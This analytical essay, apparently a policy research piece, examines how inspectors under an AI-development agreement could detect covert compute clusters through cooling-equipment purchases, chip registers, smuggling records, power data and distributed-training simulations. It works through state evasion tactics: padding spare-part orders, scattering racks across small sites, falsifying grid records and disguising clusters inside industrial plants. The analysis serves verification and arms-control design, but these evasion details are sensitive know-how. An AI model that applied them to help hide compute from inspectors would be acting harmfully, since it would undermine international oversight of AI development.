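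TrendForce expects shipments of Nvidia's racks to double in 2026 and to grow by more than 30% in 2027. The order would then be 1.8% of sales in 2025, 0.9% in 2026 and 0.7% in 2027. If the assumptions are off by a factor of two, the 2026 share would be between about 0.5% and 2%. The order would be a smaller share of the wider liquid-cooling market, which also serves Google's and AMD's chips.

An order of that size could easily go unnoticed in sales totals, but inspectors under an agreement could compare each delivery with the register of declared sites. If the delivery addresses are true, a CDU sent to an address missing from the register would stand out however many others the maker had sold, so the growth of the market would matter much less.

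Declared sites are the weak point in monitoring purchases, because their orders can hide equipment meant for a covert site. At Vertiv's ratio of one coolant distribution unit (CDU) to four racks, a site with 10,000 racks needs 2,500 CDUs. If its owner ordered 2,640 and sent the extra 140 elsewhere, the surplus of under 6% could pass for spares. Inspectors would have to count both the installed CDUs and the spares to notice. A state with several large declared sites could divide the surplus among them so that each site's share fell within the normal variation between designs.

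Spreading a cluster across several buildings makes it harder to detect with satellite images and electricity meters than with purchase records. If the state splits its 550 racks evenly among 20 buildings, each building gives off a twentieth of the heat and draws a twentieth of the power, but the state still has to buy the same total amount of cooling and power equipment. An inspector who can add up purchases across shell companies would find equipment for all 550 racks.

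Purchase records are almost useless for detecting a single rack. The rack would be one of about 60,000 sold in 2026, and the purchase of its radiator could look like the replacement of a broken one.

### Export rules for cooling equipment

US export controls are the most developed system for monitoring trade in AI hardware, and they deal almost entirely with chips. They cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, supercomputers, and the machines that make advanced chips, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls.

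The US export control list includes one kind of cooling equipment. According to *Group A — Systems, Equipment & Components*, entry 3A003 covers closed-loop systems that spray electronics with a dielectric fluid (one that does not conduct electricity) in a sealed enclosure. Direct-to-chip cooling instead keeps its liquid inside cold plates. Goods that are subject to the rules but not on the list are classed as EAR99, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Sellers can export most EAR99 goods without a license. Ordinary cold plates, CDUs and dry coolers are probably EAR99, although a US seller would still need a license to supply a buyer on the government's blacklist.

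US export controls give suppliers a reason to keep records on their customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advises that the government expects data centers, their customers and their suppliers to carry out due diligence. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites official guidance that a seller who proceeds despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as having known of a violation. A manufacturer of coolant distribution units (CDUs) that follows such advice would have a record of the buyer's name, the delivery address and the stated purpose.

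However, inspectors would have no export license to lead them to that file, and US rules may not apply to a Taiwanese or Chinese maker. The draft treaty would cover more because it defines AI hardware more broadly.

### Smuggled servers and smuggled racks

Smuggling into China provides the best evidence of how hardware escapes controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into the country through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all AI computing in China. Publicly alleged cases account for about 282,000 H100e, but courts have not yet ruled on most of these cases.

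Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that the new racks were too large to smuggle. He told Bloomberg that the Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and that there was no evidence of any diversion, Fortune reports. Evidence of diversion has since emerged, but his argument about size has some support. The chip models named in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases are A100s, H100s and B200s. The B200 is the Blackwell chip sold in air-cooled servers of eight, and the GB200 does not appear in the list.

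Smugglers and their customers also seem to prefer eight-GPU servers to the NVL72 because the smaller machines are easier to move in secret, according to six unnamed sources in The Information, whose account is relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The sources said that shell companies set up complete data centers in Southeast Asia and waited for the server makers' contractors to inspect them. Smugglers then took the data centers apart and carried the servers into China in suitcases. Nvidia called the story far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of such sites.

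Maintenance may matter as much as weight. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times report from July 2025, quotes industry insiders who considered the B200 easier to maintain than the Grace Blackwell series. A liquid-cooled rack that leaks or clogs needs trained staff to fix it, and smugglers' customers cannot get support from Nvidia.

The main counterevidence comes from the same report, in which one Chinese distributor claimed to have sold ten GB200 racks at close to 40 million yuan. That figure makes sense only as a price per rack, or about $5.6 million. The Financial Times did not verify the sales, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers smuggled into China, despite their two-ton weight*.

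If the price is real, it suggests that moving a rack costs smugglers only about 13% more than moving servers with the same computing power. Quartz reports a price of $489,000 for a smuggled B200 "rack", which at that price is probably a single eight-GPU server in a cabinet. That is about $27,000 per H100e, compared with about $31,000 for the GB200. The estimated premium rests on one seller's claim.

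Weight is also a weaker barrier than Huang implied, because smugglers could take a rack apart and ship the computing trays separately. At the destination, they would then need a frame, a busbar, manifolds and the cabling that joins the trays. Density helps inspectors most by creating a need for these extra parts, since an eight-GPU server works without them once it is plugged in.

Some Chinese users avoid the problem by using racks abroad. An Indonesian telecommunications company bought 32 GB200 racks (about 5,800 H100e) and rents their computing power to a Chinese startup, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Lawyers say this is legal. A state could evade an agreement the same way, by using racks in a country that had not signed it.

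### How the checks failed

Several cases show what happened when sellers did keep records and inspect their customers. In the largest, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people linked to Supermicro. Epoch AI estimates that the servers at issue were worth $2.5 billion and provided about 141,000 H100e of computing capacity. That equals 775 GB200 racks, which makes the alleged scheme larger than the 550-rack cluster. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of the servers reached China.

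In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, prosecutors say that the inspectors saw dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, a recording showed people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a government inspection. One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty, another denies the charges, and the third is at large.

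Supermicro's subsidiary in Taiwan has stricter rules for B300 servers. It sells them only to approved buyers who promise not to re-export them, and an order of eight or more triggers an inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that a trading company got onto the approved list and ordered 130 servers through a distributor, declaring itself the final user. Ordering through the distributor kept Supermicro from examining the buyer directly. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers entered China.

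The 130 servers have about as much computing power as 13 dense racks. A rule that starts inspections at eight units would have caught an order of eight servers, with about 150 H100e, but missed an order of seven NVL72 racks, with nearly 1,300 H100e. Any such threshold has to be based on computing power rather than the number of units.

These failures would worry an inspectorate that relied on cooling suppliers. Smugglers deceived companies that had a legal duty to check sales, even though the products carried serial numbers and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Makers of pumps and heat exchangers have less reason to look closely. US authorities have also tried to track the goods directly. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments* describes trackers in packaging, servers and racks. But smugglers know about the trackers, and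 in one case a suspect told accomplices to check for one.

Public records show very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million. At the prices in the Supermicro case, these purchases and shipments amount to fewer than 900 H100e, about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, partly because it searched only six months of government records.

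The smugglers in all these cases were also private groups evading governments. A state running a covert cluster could let its own shipments through customs, and might have the chips in the country before an agreement took effect.

### Racks from Huawei

China could supply a covert cluster from its own industry, and no foreign seller would then have a record. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips into one liquid-cooled system. Its performance matches the GB200 NVL72 in some respects, according to Tom's Hardware. The site also cites reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not train a new model on Ascend servers and went back to Nvidia hardware. Huawei's systems seem to have worked better for DeepSeek in running finished models than in training.

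The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, so it is a rack-scale system only in a loose sense. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it performs 300 quadrillion dense 16-bit operations per second and draws about 560 kW. It therefore provides roughly 300 H100e and draws 35 kW per rack, which makes it less dense than a rack of H100 servers. A CloudMatrix cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 5,300 racks and 185 MW, nearly three times the power of an equivalent cluster of GB200 racks. At the floor areas worked out earlier, its hall and cooling plant would cover about 41,000 square meters instead of 6,100.

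Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, is more compact. Huawei announced it for late 2026 and says it will fit 8,192 chips into 160 cabinets on about 1,000 square meters and perform 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 4,000 H100e, so a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 25 systems and about 25,000 square meters, the same area as the H100 site.

If China bought the equipment at home, there would be no foreign purchase records, but the site would need more power and space than one with Nvidia's best racks, making it easier to find in overhead images or grid data. Inspectors would also need records from Chinese chip factories, cooling companies and transformer makers, which they could get only under an agreement China had signed. The number of Ascend chips China can make would limit its covert clusters more than the supply of cold plates would.

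### Tracking chips or searching for sites

Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more promising than searching for data centers, even though the failures in the smuggling cases might seem to count against any system based on records. Their reasons hold whether or not the hardware is dense.

One argument that covert clusters could escape detection starts with training runs split among several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could replace one site with 100,000, perhaps at 30% higher cost. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, and a state that already had the chips could probably hide it. GB200 hardware could provide the same computing power in only 28 racks, which would draw about 3 MW, so newer hardware has strengthened this part of the argument.

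Another argument for searching for chips rather than data centers is that chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. In 2024, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would lead inspectors into many buildings that the agreement did not cover, including some that house classified government networks. The same objection applies to a search for transformers or chillers. It applies less to a search for coolant distribution units (CDUs), because fewer of them serve anything other than AI.

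Finally, the supply chain for AI chips has few producers. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. No part of the cooling or power supply chain is as hard to replicate. A state that lost access to foreign CDUs could have a machine shop build some from pumps and plate heat exchangers, but it could not yet build a secret factory for leading AI chips.

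Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include a register of chip locations. Their list of measures has no category for purchases of cooling or power equipment.

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check such a register by verifying the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory to the shredder. If a share $q$ of the registered chips is missing, the sample size needed to find at least one missing chip with probability $g$ is

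$$n = \frac{\ln(1-g)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

Suppose the register lists 20.2 million chips, and a state has moved the 39,600 GPUs of 550 racks to a secret site. About 0.2% of the registered chips are then missing, and inspectors need to sample about 1,500 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one rack of 72 GPUs is missing, they need to sample about 840,000. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a large cluster but badly for a single rack, much like every other method so far. It also can't detect chips that never entered the register, because only factory records can reveal those.

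Dense racks make the sample easier to check because the 72 chips in a rack share one location and usually stay together. The use of a hair dryer in the Supermicro case shows why Baker and colleagues want identifiers that are hard to fake, since a sticker can be enough to pass off a dummy as a registered server.

Suppliers' records may show where a covert cluster is, whereas a missing chip shows only that a violation occurred. Baker and colleagues include information from data center suppliers among their supplementary mechanisms, because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. They class it as supplementary because it would not be conclusive alone or because a careful state could evade it. The heavy equipment a cluster needs has to be delivered by truck, so the driver and the installer know the site's location.

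Evading one check can also expose the operator to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds underwater to avoid satellites and then has to hire one of the few companies that have done such work, whose staff may reveal the project. Liquid cooling had a similar but smaller effect when few contractors could install it. As it becomes routine, a state can find more experienced crews, and each crew has less reason to remember the job.

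Scher and Thiergart also favor both tracking chips from production and having inspectors watch for new data centers. Cooling and power records can connect the two methods. If the chip register shows that 40,000 GPUs are missing, inspectors can ask a few manufacturers where they delivered 140 CDUs, which is a much narrower question than which of a country's warehouses might hide a cluster.

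## Choosing between dense, air-cooled and scattered hardware

A state that plans to break an agreement can buy dense racks, stay with air-cooled servers, or scatter its chips among many small sites linked over the internet. The choice between dense and air-cooled hardware has little effect on detection. Scattering has a much larger effect because inspectors then have to rely on records and staff instead of satellite images, and the state has more control over those records and staff.

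### Three ways to house 10,000 H100e

The table compares three clusters with the same rated computing power, all built from Blackwell chips. The trace strengths are judgments based on the evidence so far, since nobody has tested these detection methods against a hidden cluster.

| | One dense site | One air-cooled site | 55 small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 55 GB200 racks | 556 eight-GPU servers | One GB200 rack each |
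| Power of the computing hardware | 6.6 MW | 7.9 MW | 120 kW each |
| Hall and cooling plant | 610 m² | About 2,100 m² | 11 m² each |
| Satellite images | Moderate | Moderate | Very weak |
| Power records | Moderate | Moderate | Weak at each site, but 55 chances |
| Purchases | Weak to moderate (about 14 CDUs) | Weak | Weak to moderate (55 radiators) |
| Human sources | Moderate | Moderate | Stronger, because more people take part |
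| What the operator loses | Easy repairs and transport | Speed in large training runs | Most of its training capacity |

With switches and storage, the dense cluster needs about 8 MW of IT power, just below the 10 MW threshold for satellite detection. The air-cooled cluster comes closer to that threshold because its servers draw about a fifth more power. Its building is over three times as large, but 2,100 square meters is still an ordinary size for a warehouse. An inspector looking at either site from above would mainly notice the cooling plant.

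The air-cooled operator doesn't need to order CDUs and can replace a broken server without draining any pipes. But its chips are closely linked in groups of eight instead of 72. Nvidia projects that GB200 racks will train models faster than their arithmetic rating alone would suggest. If the larger groups explain all of that extra speed, the air-cooled operator would need up to 1.6 times as many chips to train a very large model. The difference in chips needed would be much smaller for running finished models. Blackwell is also the last generation with an air-cooled option, because Rubin servers need liquid cooling.

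The small sites are the hardest to maintain. Meta's Llama 3 training run averaged one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 55 racks would have nearly two interruptions a day. Software can handle some of them, but a technician would have to drive to the site for the others.

### Training over ordinary internet lines

Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, in which a model trains across several clusters, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the hardware. They warn that such methods could make training harder to detect and shut down. A state that scatters its own chips would be doing distributed training.

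In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. The DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) family of methods makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites average their changes, as with Parshall's islands.

Compression reduces the traffic further. For a model with 160 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the changes take up 320 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them at 100 megabits per second would take about seven hours. Compressing them 150-fold cuts that to just under three minutes, and a newer version of the method lets the chips keep training during the transfer.

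*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how far an evader could get this way. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty. In the simulation, every site stays within the draft's limit of 16 H100e and has a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection with a 100-millisecond delay. The run may last 740 days. Meanwhile, inspectors monitor internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and they visit suspected sites.

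The next table gives the cheapest configurations that Rahman found. For comparison, the last column shows how many GB200 racks, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, could do the same work at a single site in the same time.

| Training run | Small sites | Hardware cost | GB200 racks at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ operations (draft treaty's limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.1 |
| $10^{25}$ operations | 34 | $31 million | 1.1 |
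| GPT-4, $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 101 | $91 million | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1, $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 625 | $441 million | 4.1 |
| $10^{26}$ operations | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 11 |

The last row has 75,296 H100s doing the work of about 2,000 at one site. Part of the loss comes from the training method. Rahman multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency

$$E = E_{\text{drift}} \, E_{\text{compression}} \, E_{\text{averaging}} \, E_{\text{sharing}}.$$

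The factor $E_{\text{drift}}$ accounts for drift between copies when sites take $H$ steps between exchanges. It falls with the logarithm of $H$ and is about 0.91 for a 250-billion-parameter model at $H = 50$. Compression causes a loss of about 1% ($E_{\text{compression}} = 0.99$).

In most configurations, $E_{\text{averaging}}$ is by far the largest loss, ranging from 0.90 down to 0.15, because averaging many copies of the model can give a worse model than any of them. If two copies improve in different directions, like hikers descending into valleys on either side of a hill, their average position may be on top of the hill. $E_{\text{sharing}}$ applies only when one copy of the model is too large for a single site, so several sites must share it and exchange intermediate results during every step. The $10^{26}$ run needs this arrangement, and its chips would presumably spend most of their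 time waiting for data.

Small sites also limit the size of the model, because an evader with too little memory has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. When Rahman corrects for this, the $10^{26}$ run produces a model no better than an efficient run of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ would. Two or three GB200 racks at one site could manage that efficient run. The correction is too harsh for mild cases, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run, but this case is not mild, since the model gets 51 times the efficient amount of data.

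Faster lines reduce both the number of sites and the cost. At 1 gigabit per second, the $10^{25}$ run needs 16 sites and costs $13 million, instead of 34 sites and $31 million. At 30 megabits per second it needs 168 sites, and at 10 megabits more than 3,000. Latency hardly matters because each exchange takes minutes.

### How far the experiments reach

Rahman fitted the simulation's main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this kind was Covenant-72B, released in 2026, which had 72.7 billion parameters and used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about half the draft treaty's limit.

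Covenant-72B nevertheless supports the parts of the simulation that it tested. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the model matched Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, with much less training data. Its developers also compressed the exchanges 146-fold with almost no loss of quality. Rahman had assumed 16-fold compression and raised the figure after seeing this result.

Google researchers published another advance, Decoupled DiLoCo, in 2026. With this method, sites no longer wait for the slowest one. A coordinator merges their updates as soon as enough arrive and weights each by the amount of work it represents. The run can therefore continue if some sites are lost, and it can mix different kinds of chips. An evader could combine old, unregistered chips with newer ones, and inspectors would not stop the run by closing one site.

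Rahman concludes that scattered hardware below every proposed monitoring limit could train models that exceed every existing or proposed training limit. This seems solid for $10^{24}$ operations, because the run needs only two sites and the extrapolation is small. The further claim that such models could match current frontier models in capability is much weaker, because even the largest configuration, after the correction for model size, provides about a third of the computing that went into GPT-5, a 2025 model.

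### A dense rack at each site

Dense racks do not help an evader who keeps every site below the limit. The six Blackwell GPUs that fit under it draw less power than 16 H100s but provide no more computing.

An evader who ignores the limit can get about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 740 days from one GB200 rack running at 40% of its peak speed. That is nearly as many as the 34 small sites in the simulation perform, and the rack needs no internet traffic and has no averaging losses. Even at the $5.6 million that a Chinese distributor reportedly charged for a smuggled rack, it costs less than a fifth as much as the 34 sites.

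The rack's memory also matters. Rahman fits about 91 billion parameters into the 1,280 GB of memory on 16 H100s. At a similar ratio, the 13.4 TB in a GB200 rack could hold 800 billion or more. That is close to the efficient size for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, by the common rule of about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training data per parameter. Each site in a network of such racks could therefore hold a full copy of a large model, which would avoid both undersized models and the constant traffic between sites that share a single model.

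Most of this gain comes from having 72 modern chips in one place rather than from density. Nine air-cooled Blackwell servers in one room have about as much computing power and memory as the rack, which is more compact and somewhat faster. The links between the servers are slower than those inside the rack but still thousands of times faster than the evader's internet line.

Scattering the hardware wastes much of its training capacity, even with a rack at each site. The simulated efficiency is 0.37 with 34 sites and 0.26 with 101, so 55 scattered racks would probably do about a third of the training they could do together. Larger models would raise that share, but each rack computes about 11 times as fast as a small site and would need a faster connection to keep up. If the estimate of a third is right, the 55 racks would train about as fast as 18 racks in one building. Those 18 would draw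 2.2 MW, well below the 10 MW threshold. A state that wanted to train a model secretly would therefore do better with a few sites of one or two megawatts than with dozens of single racks.

The loss is much smaller for other work, like running a finished model, because each rack can run its own copy independently. Rahman notes that the later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, also suit scattered hardware better than the first stage does.

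A dense rack has one drawback for the evader, which is that a single undeclared GB200 rack is over ten times the limit and therefore a violation by itself. If inspectors find a node of 16 H100e instead, its owner can say that it is a lawful small cluster.

### What would expose the small sites

The possibility of such denials led to a change in the draft treaty. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original text already covered chips at different addresses if they worked together on the same job. Inspectors would have struggled to prove that they did. The original text also covered chips that exchanged data at more than 25 gigabits per second, but DiLoCo needs far less.

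MIRI's researchers therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 GB. Without it, an evader could fill a site with 50 older A100 chips, which stay just under 16 H100e but have 4,000 GB of memory and can hold a much larger model. According to Rahman, under the new limit an evader needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a $10^{25}$ FLOP run costs about 50% more. In its earlier summary, MIRI said the cost nearly doubles, so the exact effect is uncertain.

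The next table gives Rahman's ratings of how well each measure would work against a scattered cluster.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

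Limits on internet speed would also burden everyone else, so Rahman advises against them. Monitoring traffic fails because most of it is encrypted and the sites need less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can handle. The operator could also vary when the sites exchange data or route the data through intermediaries.

Parshall found that in a country with honest grid records, inspectors could narrow the search for private evaders to a manageable number of flat electrical loads. Rahman's earlier expectation that heat and electricity would reveal nothing at sites this small is too pessimistic for such cases. The inefficiency of scattered training also makes it easier to find, as well as more expensive, because a run needs more sites. Parshall assumed almost no loss from scattering, so a $10^{26}$ run needed only 131 small sites. If it really takes 4,706, Parshall's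 formula gives about 75 visits a year instead of some 2,600.

Scattering hardware also raises the risk of exposure by staff, because each site needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report it. MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites, several times the number in the later paper's largest configuration. Even a few hundred sites would need far more people than a single building. Rahman suggests rewarding informants through a scheme modeled on a US program for reporting securities fraud, which pays them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty.

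One discovery may lead to others, since a site's records and connections can point to the rest of the network. Training can continue without the lost site, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites in a coordinated operation. Finding every site matters less if proof of one violation is enough to trigger a response under the agreement.

### Combining the methods

No single method has to be very good if inspectors use several. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. If the methods find a cluster with chances $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, it stays hidden only when all of them miss it, so the chance that at least one finds it is

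$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

The following table is purely illustrative. Its chances are invented and apply to the whole life of each 10,000 H100e cluster.

| Method | One dense site | One air-cooled site | 55 one-rack sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Power records | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| Purchases | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Human sources | 40% | 40% | 67% |
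| **All four** | **83%** | **81%** | **85%** |
| **All four, if the state controls grid records and staff** | **62%** | **57%** | **32%** |

The chance that every method misses the dense site is $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.168$, so the chance of detection is 83%. The two single sites differ only because the example assumes that orders for CDUs add ten percentage points to one method's chance of detection. Doubling those ten points would raise the dense site's overall chance of detection by only a few points.

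By the same rule, risk grows with the number of sites and people. If power records have a 1% chance of exposing each small site, the chance that they expose at least one of 55 sites is $1 - 0.99^{55}$, or 42%. If each person who knows about the cluster has a 1% chance of giving it away, the risk is 40% with 50 people and 67% with 110.

The rule fails when one countermeasure defeats several detection methods at once. Suppose the operator puts the dense cluster inside a chemical plant, which already has large coolers and a high electricity bill and regularly buys industrial equipment. If the cover works, satellites, power records and purchase records no longer reveal the cluster, and the chance of detection falls from 83% to the 40% that human sources alone provide.

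Suppose instead that the cover works half the time. The chance of detection then averages 62%. An analyst who halved the first three chances and applied the rule as if the methods were independent would get 66%. The gap is modest here, but it grows as more methods share the same weakness.

A government can create such a weakness at home by falsifying grid records and choosing loyal staff. The last row of the table sets the chance of detection through power records to zero and reduces each person's chance of exposing the cluster from 1% to 0.1%. The scattered cluster then becomes the least likely of the three to be found, because most of its risk of detection came from records and people. If the state also buys its equipment at home, where foreign inspectors cannot see the orders, the chance of finding the scattered cluster drops to about 15%, compared with 52% for either single site.

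So scattering suits a government better than a private group, if the government can accept the loss in training. A private group cannot rewrite the utility's records and would have to trust many more people. Rahman's ratings of whistleblower programs fit this pattern, since they are high against private groups and low against states.

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, and three of them depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. They acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie undetected. A state that selects its staff carefully weakens both layers at once, along with any intelligence that comes from informants. Intercepted messages would be less affected, so the intelligence layer would keep some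 of its independence.

### The estimate in AI 2040

The most detailed public estimate of a covert project comes from Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. A supplement on covert projects examines how one side might cheat.

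The forecasters start with chips. They estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. Their median estimate, before allowing for detection, was about 1.5 million H100e. One branch of the scenario assumes that China diverts about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

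Past smuggling suggests that 500,000 is a reasonable size. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, by private networks and with no agreement's inspectors looking for them. A state might do better than smugglers, but tighter tracking of chips would make that harder. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten uses for hidden chips is slightly above the top of the forecasters' range and would be 3 million H100e of the 2029 stock.

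The forecasters put the chance that a covert project reaches AI better than top human experts before 2040, without being found, at around 10%. They think the deal is about 50% likely to collapse or seriously weaken by then. A hidden project might also fail for lack of computing, so the chance that inspectors find it may be below 90%. If an undisturbed project had an even chance of success, for example, the 10% figure would imply a 20% chance that a successful one stayed hidden.

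The estimate depends on slow progress. The forecasters expect the project to have about a thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that the owner of a hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That leaves inspectors much longer to find the cluster than the year or less in Gan's model.

Most of these inputs rest on judgment. Chip production and past smuggling provide some data on how much a state could divert. There is no comparable data on how well a state could keep such a project secret for ten years, or how quickly its researchers would progress with so little computing power. The forecasters report that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

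The estimate of a covert cluster's size depends on how many chips a state can divert and how well each chip performs, not on rack density. Reaching 500,000 H100e takes nearly 200,000 GPUs at GB200 ratings but only about 56,000 at Rubin's 8-bit rating, so a state using Rubin would have fewer GPUs to steal and hide.

Density could affect the chance of discovery only through the buildings, cooling and purchases, and its effects there are small and partly cancel out. The project's total power matters far more. With GB200 hardware, 500,000 H100e need about 2,750 racks and 400 MW of IT power, the equivalent of 50 copies of the dense site compared above. If each copy had a 5% chance of discovery and the chances were independent, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If all 50 used the same disguise, that chance could be much closer to 5%.
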